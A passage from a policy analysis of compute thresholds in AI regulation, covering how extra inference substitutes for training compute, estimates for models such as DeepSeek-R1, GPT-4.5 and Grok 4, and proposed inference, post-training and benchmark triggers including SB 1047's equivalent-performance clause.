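All these figures assume that someone can pick out the right answer. Unit tests do that for programs and proof checkers do it for formal proofs, though both tests and benchmarks have flaws. About 11% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, for example, had tests that gave inconsistent results. For mathematics problems in plain language, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and using a second model to score the answers. When they raised the number of attempts by Meta's small Llama 3 model from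 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the success rate of the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Success levelled off at about 100 attempts because the methods could not pick out rare correct answers among thousands of wrong ones.

Whether repeated sampling makes a model more dangerous therefore depends on how easily someone can check its answers. An attacker can test a supposed software exploit by running it, but there is no such quick test for advice on growing a pathogen, so more sampling would add much less danger.

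When answers can be checked, sampling many of them from a smaller model can make up for a large difference in training compute. Meta used about nine times as much compute to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as the 8-billion version. Yet at equal inference compute, the smaller model always had higher coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one sample) on two sets of mathematics problems and one of formal proofs. The larger model almost always did better on programming contests. Pistillo and Villalobos concluded from the same data that, on a coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of more than 100.

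### Measurements on reasoning models

The attempts that Brown and colleagues studied were independent of one another, whereas a model like o1 can correct itself within a single answer. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis of August 2026 is the first of these estimates to use data mainly from the period of reasoning models. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of many models' training compute with the scores and token counts that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis collected for them. Its four main benchmarks are GPQA's hardest questions, the 2025 AIME, a very difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents.

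For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute, divided the runs into eight bands by tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. Models with more training compute scored higher at any number of tokens. In every half-year period, scores rose more slowly as token use grew and eventually stopped rising. On most of the benchmarks, newer models could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising, but the gain from each further increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

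The exchange rate comes from the point at which each group reaches 70% on GPQA. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, but the published token counts give a lower figure:

1,600,000 ÷ 111,300 ≈ 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

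Exactly 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25, and the smaller models would have needed 2.8 million tokens. Either factor is within the one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson had proposed, so the discrepancy does not affect the main conclusion, though it does make inference a somewhat better substitute than the headline figure suggests.

Tokens are also only a rough measure of compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, because a larger model performs more operations per token. Pistillo and Villalobos note that when developers keep model size and data in the usual proportion, compute per token grows roughly with the square root of training compute. A model trained with ten times the compute would then need about 3.2 times as many operations per token. Using 14 times as many tokens, the smaller models would therefore need only four or five times as much inference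 compute, less than the earlier estimates implied. This correction is approximate because, as Ruiloba Portilla also found, developers increasingly train smaller models on more data than the usual proportion calls for.

The analysis has weaknesses that also affect the plateau finding. Its curves compare different models at different budgets rather than following one model as its budget grows, so some of the flattening could come from models that use many tokens to little effect. Few runs remain in each group once the data are split by training compute, tokens and release date, and developers have not disclosed most of the training figures.

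A comparison of two OpenAI models avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, having used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score also rose about five times as fast with added tokens as the smaller model's did. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service. These rates are based on only two settings per model, low and high effort. They suggest that small models can use extra thinking to catch up on easier tasks but fall further behind on harder ones, which are more relevant to dangerous capabilities.

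Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A finding that training-compute thresholds still work helps the case for that proposal, although the data are public and Ruiloba Portilla is explicit about the gaps in the analysis.

### Could a 10^24 model match a 10^27 one?

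Ord's example spends four orders of magnitude of extra inference to gain three of training. Dividing four by an exchange rate gives the gain if nothing stops it. At Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate,

24 + (4 ÷ 1.4) = 26.9, or about 7 × 10^26 operations.

The table applies the same calculation to the other estimates. The last column shows how much training compute inference could save, according to each source, or how much training compute the source's data covered.

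| Estimate | Orders of magnitude of inference per order of training | Ord's 10^24 model would match | Orders of magnitude of training saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, AlphaCode | 1.5 | 10^26.7 | About 1 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, cheaply checked tasks | 2 | 10^26 | 3 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 1 to 1.5 | 10^26.7 to 10^28 | About 2 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 1.5 to 1.7 | 10^26.4 to 10^26.7 | 3 to 4 |
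| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 1.4 | 10^26.9 | 1 (measured) |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 1.2 | 10^27.3 | 1 (measured) |

Ord's exchange rate holds up well. On every estimate, the model would reach at least 10^26 if the gains continued, and several estimates come close to his 10^27. His example is weaker on where the gains level off, because it needs inference to replace three orders of magnitude of training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos expect a saving that large only in mathematics and coding. For most tasks they put the limit at two orders of magnitude, which would leave the model at about 10^26. Ruiloba Portilla measured a saving of only one order of magnitude. Epoch AI also describes the trade-off as working only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude.

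Much smaller savings in training compute, however, are enough to matter for the legal thresholds. A model trained with 10^24 operations is only one order of magnitude below the European threshold of 10^25, and in Ruiloba Portilla's data, models make up that difference on GPQA with about 14 times the tokens. The American threshold of 10^26 is two orders away, near the limit of what extra inference can make up on most tasks. But a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the American figure, could close the gap with two to three times the tokens. The plateau rules out the most dramatic version of Ord's worry, but models in a wide range below each threshold can still match one above it.

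Ruiloba Portilla's measurements also leave out the repeated sampling that Brown and colleagues tested, because each is a single run of the benchmark. A user could combine long reasoning with repeated sampling by running a model many times and checking the results. On tasks with a reliable check, this would push the plateau further out, but no one has measured by how much.

Cost is a less durable barrier. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach that score, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. After allowing for the higher price per token, the cost had fallen about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI puts the general decline at very roughly five- to tenfold a year for a fixed level of ability.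 Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a broad set of benchmarks falls much faster, by 73-fold a year. That estimate drops to 27-fold with a different averaging method and without the results distorted by o1's very high cost. At any of these rates, an amount of inference that only a large company can afford today will be affordable for many others in a few years.

### Inference that becomes training

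Developers also run inference while building a model, since every attempt at a problem in reinforcement learning is inference. In Ord's reading, this inference counts towards the EU's cumulative total, but inference for users does not. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of compute for inference and face different duties, depending on whether the output goes to users or back into training.

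At first, the distinction made little practical difference because reinforcement learning used so little compute. In Ord's illustration, it brought o1's total to 1.01 times the pre-training compute and o3's to 1.1 times. OpenAI would then have scaled up reinforcement learning tenfold while increasing total training compute by only 9%, which would have had little effect on whether a model crossed a threshold based on that total. Yet he estimates that this step improved performance as much as letting o1 think for three times as long.

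Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, further growth in it substantially raises the training-compute total again. Another tenfold increase takes the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. Ord thinks developers will gain little from that extra compute. He compared the slopes in OpenAI's two o1 charts and found that a hundredfold increase in inference raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference. After also accounting for the exchange rate between inference and pre-training, he concluded that reinforcement learning would have to grow a million-fold to deliver an improvement like the one between successive GPT generations.

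Epoch AI's 2026 article disputes how much can be concluded from those charts. The estimate depends on slopes based on a few data points, and better training methods can change those slopes. In one study of smaller training runs, an improved algorithm gained more than twice as much as a standard one from the same increase in compute. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small share of the cost. Epoch AI agrees with Ord, though, that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from enabling models to use longer outputs.

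Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model it probably came from, and found that reinforcement learning let it make productive use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. Extra inference at deployment often helps only after extra training has taught a model to use it. A developer that wants to move the plateau to a higher level of inference therefore has to use more training compute, which brings the model closer to the threshold.

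Developers can also use inference to make training data. Ord uses AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go without human games, to show how far this could go. DeepMind began with an untrained network and had it play 25,000 games against itself. For each move, a search procedure ran the network thousands of times, which produced far better play than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, and repeated the process with the improved network. Within 36 hours the program had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. The finished network played at a professional level even without the search. Its rating was 3,055 without the search and 5,185 with it.

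If the same loop worked for language models, a developer could use a lot of inference once and then sell a model that answers quickly and cheaply. Ord points out that no one had visibly succeeded with it by October 2025 and that each round might yield less than the last. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the conditions for it are emerging, because smaller models and cheaper inference reduce the cost of producing long chains of reasoning for training. The data cannot show whether any company is running such a loop.

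A rule that counts training compute must also specify which compute to include. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) asks whether the total for a small model should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar reuse of an existing model can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten, so the choice can make a large difference to the total.

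### Where well-known models fell

OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training compute. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts o1 probably above the European threshold of 10^25 operations, and o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably below it because of their small size. Reasoning models from the same company that used the same method could thus fall on either side of the threshold.

DeepSeek-R1 is a clearer case. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 machine-learning conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, gives R1's training compute as about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the European threshold, and notes that R1 matched o1's reported performance. The poster treats R1 as an example of long reasoning bringing a model below the threshold up to the frontier. Long reasoning explains how R1 could compete with much larger models that answered at once, but not why it matched o1, which also reasoned at length.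 If o1 did exceed 10^25 operations, DeepSeek needed less training compute for a similar result because its methods were more efficient. Heim and Koessler had recognised this problem before either model existed.

For the largest models, the question is whether they crossed the American threshold. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows how much the answer can depend on the method. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list estimated 6.4 × 10^25 operations, based on benchmark scores. Epoch AI later put more weight on the hardware and estimated that OpenAI had used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. That is 86 million to 396 million chip-hours. At the pace Meta achieved with its largest Llama model, those chips would have performed

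between 1.1 × 10^26 and 4.8 × 10^26 operations.

The benchmark method puts GPT-4.5 below the American threshold, while the hardware method puts it above. The hardware method is probably more reliable here, because the benchmark method relies on a typical relationship between compute and scores, and GPT-4.5 was disappointing for its size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

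Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is easier to place relative to the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that its training run took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and in July 2026 still described the run as the largest known. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. At Meta's rate of operations per H100-hour, that chip time would give about 3 × 10^26 operations, still three times the threshold.

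The size of Grok 4's reinforcement-learning share is less certain. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported the company's statement that it had used ten times as much compute for this stage as for Grok 3, and xAI's launch chart showed the stage about level with pre-training. If the chart compared chip time, reinforcement learning might have used only about half as many operations as pre-training, because much of it is inference, during which chips do less work per hour. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5 to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% in pre-training. A law that left out post-training would then miss perhaps a third of Grok 4's total operations, rather than half.

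| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Undisclosed | Probably | No evidence that it was |
| o1-mini | Undisclosed | Probably not | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 from benchmarks, 1.1 to 4.8 × 10^26 from hardware | Yes | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Uncertain |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
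| GPT-5 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Probably | Uncertain |

GPT-5 is the hardest case for a training-compute threshold. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and according to Transformer, another increase of that size would have required about 10^27 operations. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had very likely used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, developers had previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, but new reasoning techniques meant they could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million.

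OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, experiments and data than it had while competing with Anthropic. The smaller model outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. A training-compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed its more capable successor, even though the same company released both within six months. This weakens Ord's argument that the most capable models will still be those with the most training compute, at least over periods this short.

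Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to be temporary. Developers were scaling up post-training so fast that it would soon make up a large part of total training compute, and further gains would then require larger training runs again. Epoch thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Its comparison of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 also covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the company probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

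## How would an inference trigger have worked?

A lawmaker who wanted to cover a model like DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1 with training compute below both general thresholds, could have counted the compute a model uses on a single request, which reflects how long it reasons. Another option was to count the compute it uses for all its users together, which mostly reflects how popular it is. A law could also have left inference out and set a lower training threshold for models trained to reason at length.

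In early 2025, researchers proposed versions of inference, benchmark and capability triggers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) calls it prudent to include inference in any measure of performance, because developers can trade training compute for inference compute. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's voluntary code and found that none attached a duty to inference.

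### Converting inference into training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed the most precise inference trigger in February 2025. Under their rule, a model would cross the threshold if its training compute, plus the training compute equivalent to its extra inference, was high enough.

They define inference compute as the operations a model uses for one request. The calculation starts from a baseline, which is the inference compute of a model whose size and training data are in the usual proportion. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, they put the baseline at about 10^11. A regulator would then work out how many orders of magnitude the developer spends above the baseline, convert them at the exchange rate between inference and training, and add the result to the training compute. In effect,

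counted compute = training compute × 10^(extra orders of inference ÷ exchange rate),

until the gains level off.

In their example, a developer uses 10^15 operations per request instead of 10^11. Pistillo and Villalobos call this three extra orders of magnitude, worth about two orders of training compute, and get

10^24 × 10^2 = 10^26,

which is ten times the European threshold. But the step from 10^11 to 10^15 is four orders of magnitude, not three. They probably meant 10^14, a figure they use earlier and correctly describe as three orders above 10^11. The correction leaves the European result unchanged. By their own estimate, most tasks stop benefiting after two or three extra orders, so a fourth adds nothing. In mathematics and coding, where they expect gains to continue, four orders would bring the total to between 2.5 and 4.6 × 10^26. The difference affects the American threshold, because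 the executive order covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and the uncorrected example lands exactly on the line.

The baseline is a more serious problem. With about 20 training tokens per parameter, the usual proportion, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × N × 20N = 10^24, so N ≈ 91 billion parameters.

Such a model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, or 1.8 × 10^11 in total. The baseline is therefore roughly the compute needed for one token, although the rule applies to whole requests. An ordinary answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 operations, three orders of magnitude above the baseline. Read literally, the rule would treat almost any 10^24 model that writes a few paragraphs as a 10^26 model.

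A regulator could instead take the 500-token answer as the baseline. Then 10^15 operations would be one extra order of magnitude, and the same model would count as between 4.6 × 10^24 and 10^25, at most equal to the European threshold. The result ranges from about half to ten times the threshold, depending on a baseline that the law would have to define.

Pistillo and Villalobos thought developers might not exploit the gap, because heavy inference makes every interaction more expensive. But customers were willing to pay. Ord noted in his Forethought essay that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference compute.

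Their other doubt was about the number of models regulators would have to monitor. They expect inference to save up to four orders of magnitude of training compute in mathematics and coding, so a model trained with as little as 10^22 operations might match one at the American threshold. They counted hundreds of models above 10^23 and even more above 10^22, which would be hard to monitor. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, only two models exceeded 10^23 in 2017.

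### Adjustments for fine-tuning, distillation and expansion

Pistillo and Villalobos listed inference among four ways to build a stronger model without crossing a threshold, and proposed an adjustment for each. They wrote their advice for the AI Act and Executive Order 14110, although Trump had revoked the order a few weeks before their paper came out.

The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. Counting all of it would have been impractical, since Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to count fine-tuning only when it was extensive enough to create new general abilities. They took a 2% improvement in loss as the smallest one that stands out from noise, and used a scaling law to find the extra training compute that produces it:

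0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4% more compute.

They rounded this up to 15%. Fine-tuning that exceeded 15% of the original training compute, in one run or several, would count towards the American threshold. They say, for example, that the rule would cover models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. This is another error, because an extra 15% brings such a model only to about 1.7 × 10^25. A developer would have to start from about 8.7 × 10^25 to reach 10^26 with 15% of fine-tuning.

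The 15% threshold also suits reasoning models poorly. In Ord's illustration, reinforcement learning added 1% to o1's training compute and 10% to o3's, so a regulator using this rule would have ignored both increases.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and other reuse of an existing model can cut training compute by up to about ten times, and they offer two remedies. A law could cover every model whose "teacher", the model it learned from, was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Or it could lower the threshold tenfold for models built by reusing another model. They thought regulators could manage the lower threshold, because fewer than 20 organisations had trained models above 10^25 operations and fewer than 40 above 10^24. But distillation takes few resources, and they point out that a team of six built Orca, a small model that learned from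 ChatGPT and GPT-4.

In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. In experiments, this saved between 20% and 76% of the training compute, so Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the threshold for expanded models or, to be cautious, cut it to a fifth.

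| Technique | Proposed adjustment | American threshold | European threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it above 15% of original training compute | 10^26 in total | Act already counts fine-tuning |
| Distillation and other reuse | Divide the threshold by about 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| Model expansion | Lower the threshold by the compute saved | 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 |
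| Long inference | Convert it and add it to training compute | 10^26 in total | 10^25 in total |

Developers can combine these techniques. If a distilled model also reasoned at length, and the savings multiplied, the developer could need only a thousandth of the training compute that the threshold assumes. The European threshold would have to fall to 10^22 operations to catch such a model. A regulator would also need to know how each developer built its model, which counting operations does not require.

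### Counting all of a model's compute

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considered counting all the compute a model uses in development and deployment. Companies run closed models in the cloud, so he suggested making cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure responsible for the count. A provider would watch for inference compute that exceeded the model's training compute by a set margin. It would report such use unless the use was authorised or came from a trusted party, and the regulator could investigate its purpose.

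The rules of thumb for training and inference show how much use this would take. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so a model's inference compute equals its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, that is

3 × 15.6 trillion = 46.8 trillion tokens.

A service that handles a trillion tokens a day would reach the threshold in 47 days. If the regulator added up usage across all customers, the trigger would therefore cover popular models regardless of their capabilities.

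An inference trigger applied to each customer separately would miss most of the uses that worry people. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach its score on a set of very hard mathematics problems. A customer could generate that many tokens a million times on the Llama model before using as much compute as Meta used to train it, so someone who needs one working cyberattack would stay far below the trigger.

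Caputo conceded that his scheme would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because the regulator would have to learn something about what the compute was for. He also acknowledged that dangerous uses might not need extraordinary amounts of compute, in which case measuring compute would not distinguish them from safe ones. He still thought some broader form of compute governance would probably be necessary, since using a lot of compute remains a fairly reliable way to get better results.

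### A lower threshold for models trained to reason

Ord objected to including inference in the threshold. In the Forethought version of his essay, he argued that the existing laws regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". Once a threshold includes inference, the same model can be above it for one customer and below it for another, which he called a more challenging kind of rule.

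His alternative would keep the law focused on the model. It would cover every system with more than 10^26 operations of pre-training, and any system above a lower figure, perhaps 10^24, whose post-training lets it benefit from a lot of inference. The developer would know both facts before release, and the regulator would not need to monitor how people use the model.

By Epoch AI's estimates, the lower tier would have covered DeepSeek-R1, at about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 4.9 × 10^24. It would have left out gpt-oss-20b, a smaller reasoning model trained with 5.5 × 10^23. It would also have left out Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, at 6.3 × 10^24, because Meta did not train it for long reasoning. Anyone else who trained it for long reasoning would have created a covered model, and a law would have to specify whether they or Meta had to meet the duties.

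The factor of 100 between the tiers is larger than the measured gain from reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla cites a finding that, on three science and mathematics benchmarks, reasoning models match ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute. A lower tier at 10^25 would allow for that gain, and 10^24 leaves room for another factor of ten. The factor of 100 also matches the limit that Pistillo and Villalobos expect for such gains on most tasks. Dividing the European threshold by 100 would put its lower tier at 10^23, which more than 200 models exceeded.

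In his revised version, Ord accepted that two tiers would add complexity and blur the clear lines that make the existing rules effective. The phrase "post-training to enable high-inference deployment" blurs them because developers do not label their training runs this way. Setting a minimum amount of such training would not solve the problem, because *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out that the extra training can raise performance a lot with very little data and compute. The tier would also miss gains that need no extra training, such as those Brown and colleagues got by asking ordinary models the same question thousands of times.

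### A separate limit on later training

A review of proposals for international agreements, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), notes disagreement over whether a threshold should count only pre-training compute or also post-training and inference. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numerical thresholds. Only the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposal bans post-training above a numerical threshold.

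*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards AI that could outperform people at every cognitive task. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban post-training runs above 10^23 operations, and its definition of post-training includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect.

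That definition addresses models that are already public. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but governments could still stop large modifications to them. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 operations. Their proposed agreement would bar anyone from training such a model again, but people could keep using existing copies and add up to 10^23 operations of training, or 2.5% of the original total. By Ord's percentages for OpenAI's models, that limit would allow additional training on the scale of o1's but not o3's.

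The agreement does not limit how long a finished model may run to produce an answer. Its definition of restricted AI methods excludes techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Its hardware limit affects inference indirectly, because any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors could tell whether the chips were training models or running them. At the pace Meta achieved with Llama, 16 H100s would need about seven months to perform 10^23 operations.

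MIRI's limit is simpler to apply than Ord's tier because it depends only on the amount of later training, not its purpose. But crossing Ord's threshold would bring duties such as testing, whereas crossing MIRI's would be illegal, so MIRI's figure is little help to a legislature deciding where a reporting duty should start.

### Declaring a reasoning budget

A 2026 poster by Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model, and run their tests for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This avoids converting inference into another measure. Inspectors would check the declaration against signed technical specifications and detailed logs, and check the tests with benchmarks set to the declared maximum.

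The proposal responds to a gap in safety testing: a developer can test a model with short answers and then sell it with long ones, which makes the product more capable than the version tested. Caparelli Piochi cites evidence that smaller models reasoning at length can outperform models fourteen times their size at standard settings. The poster also asks developers to keep full records of a model's reasoning in high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request. It argues that none of this requires a research breakthrough and that regulators could add it as technical annexes to the code of practice under the AI Act.

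However, a declaration does not determine which models the law covers. An annex that applied only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations would miss DeepSeek-R1, the poster's example of a capable model below the threshold. The declaration would have to apply to smaller models too, or be combined with a lower threshold such as Ord's.

A limit on each call is also a poor measure of how much inference agents use, because they call a model repeatedly to carry out a task. Caparelli Piochi describes a hacking agent built on a model that seems safe when tested alone with a standard budget. The agent uses tools for running code and searching the web to list a target's weak points, try attacks on them and look up newly disclosed flaws. One task can involve hundreds of calls. If the declared maximum were 100,000 tokens per call and the agent made 300 calls, it could use 30 million tokens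 without exceeding the limit.

### Which objections apply to which proposal

The proposals fail in different places, and no single objection defeats all of them.

| Proposal | Requires watching use? | Can users get round it? | Known before training? | Needs an exchange rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert inference per request into training compute | Only token counts | Yes, with repeated requests | No | Yes, and it varies by task |
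| Count all compute, including deployment | Yes | Yes, by running the model themselves | No | No |
| Lower threshold for models trained to reason | No | Partly, with repeated requests | Yes | Once, to set the lower figure |
| Separate limit on post-training | Chips, not conversations | Yes, by using more inference | Yes | No |
| Declared reasoning budget | Only logs of budgets | Yes, with repeated requests or open weights | No | No |

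Ball objected in Hyperdimensional that to police inference, a government would have to surveil all use of language models or make developers and cloud companies do it. Besides the privacy problem, he expected such a policy to drive AI use "into the shadows" and encourage people to build AI infrastructure that governments cannot reach.

Counting tokens is less intrusive than Ball suggested. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already report the reasoning tokens used in each request, so a regulator could ask for totals without reading any conversations. Companies also keep records for their own purposes, and OpenAI stores logs for 30 days by default to detect abuse. The intrusion begins when a regulator asks who sent a large request and why. Caputo's scheme requires those answers, so Ball's objection is strongest against it. The objection is much weaker against Pistillo and Villalobos's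 rule if the regulator looks only at the budgets a developer offers, and it has almost no force against Ord's tier.

Ball's prediction about the shadows is harder to answer, because anyone with the weights of an open model can run it on their own or rented chips, where no company counts the tokens. In the example from Pistillo and Villalobos, a request of 10^15 operations takes a single H100 between about three and twenty seconds, depending on how efficiently it runs. Ord adds that developers can spread inference across many sites more easily than training, which weakens rules that rely on monitoring data centres or making cloud companies identify their customers. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing inference and found none adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

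Users can also raise the compute budget themselves. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of sending a prompt several times and choosing the best result, which leaves the compute per request unchanged. This is awkward for Pistillo and Villalobos because the experiments they use to illustrate their exchange rate measured the same technique. Their rule counts all 1,000 answers if a company's system generates them and returns one, but counts each answer separately if a customer sends 1,000 requests.

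The developer of an open-weight model has no inference budget to report. Caparelli Piochi accepts this and asks only for a note in the model's published documentation. A regulator applying the conversion would have to assume that someone will use as much inference as the model can benefit from. Every open model would then get the same upward adjustment on a given kind of task, in effect lowering the training threshold for all of them. Ord's tier has nearly the same effect and requires less arithmetic.

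The timing objection applies to every version that measures use. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, but inference compute depends on settings that the company chooses at release and can change afterwards. A model could therefore come under the law months after the company had sold access to it or published it, even if its weights had not changed. Caputo's total also depends on the number of users, which is even harder to forecast.

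Ord's tier and MIRI's limit avoid this problem because both apply to training that a developer has planned. Both rely on a guess about how much inference will add, and the guess will be wrong for some tasks. Scher and colleagues say that they would have preferred to limit training by what the finished system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training.

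## How would a benchmark or capability trigger have worked?

A legislature could make a duty depend on what a model can do, rather than on how much compute it uses for inference. One way to measure this is a general benchmark, such as a set of science questions, which shows whether a model ranks with the strongest of its time. The other is a capability evaluation, which tests for one dangerous ability, such as helping an untrained person make a pathogen. Benchmarks are cheap to run and companies advertise the scores, but a high score is only indirect evidence of danger. Capability evaluations test for the danger directly, but they take skilled people and a lot of time.

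California came close to enacting a benchmark trigger in 2024. Early drafts of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed that September, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also to models that could be expected to perform as well. The state Senate passed the bill with that clause by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### The equivalent-performance clause

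The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training compute was large enough that the model "could reasonably be expected" to match or exceed the performance of one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers were to judge this by "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models. The bill named no benchmark and set no score, so each developer would have had to choose both.

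Suppose a company was planning a training run under this clause. It had to estimate what a 10^26 model of 2024 would score, forecast its own model's scores, and compare the two. Nobody had published a model of that size, so the estimate would have been an extrapolation. The scores of Meta's 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models allow a rough one. If scores kept rising with compute at the rate they did between those two, the yardstick would have looked like this:

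| Benchmark | Meta's largest model (3.8 × 10^25) | Estimate for 10^26 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 51.1 | 53.5 |

The gaps are two or three points. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so chance alone can move a score that far. A company with a model the size of Meta's could have argued in good faith for either answer.

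Reasoning models would have made the comparison harder still. o1-preview scored far higher than GPT-4o on the AIME mathematics exam, but this made it equal to a 10^26 model only if a mathematics contest was a common measure of general performance. OpenAI could also have argued from the wording, since the clause applied to models whose training compute was large enough to produce the performance, and much of o1's performance came from longer reasoning at inference, after training.

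That wording made the California clause a compute threshold that adjusted itself, because as methods improved, fewer operations would have been enough to match the level of 2024. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "effective compute" for a measure with much the same effect, which reflects better algorithms as well as the number of operations.

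The performance clause needed the words "in 2024" to keep its standard of comparison from changing over time. Without them, a developer would have compared its model with whatever 10^26 operations could achieve at the time, and few smaller models would ever have qualified. Earlier drafting had also left the words in the first part of the definition by mistake, and a footnote in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had agreed to delete them there. In the April text they appear only in the performance clause.

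### An exemption that also used benchmarks

The same draft used benchmarks to exempt models. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" before training if its model would score lower than a reference model on every relevant benchmark and have no greater general ability. The reference model could be one that the law did not cover and that plainly lacked dangerous abilities, or one that already had an exemption.

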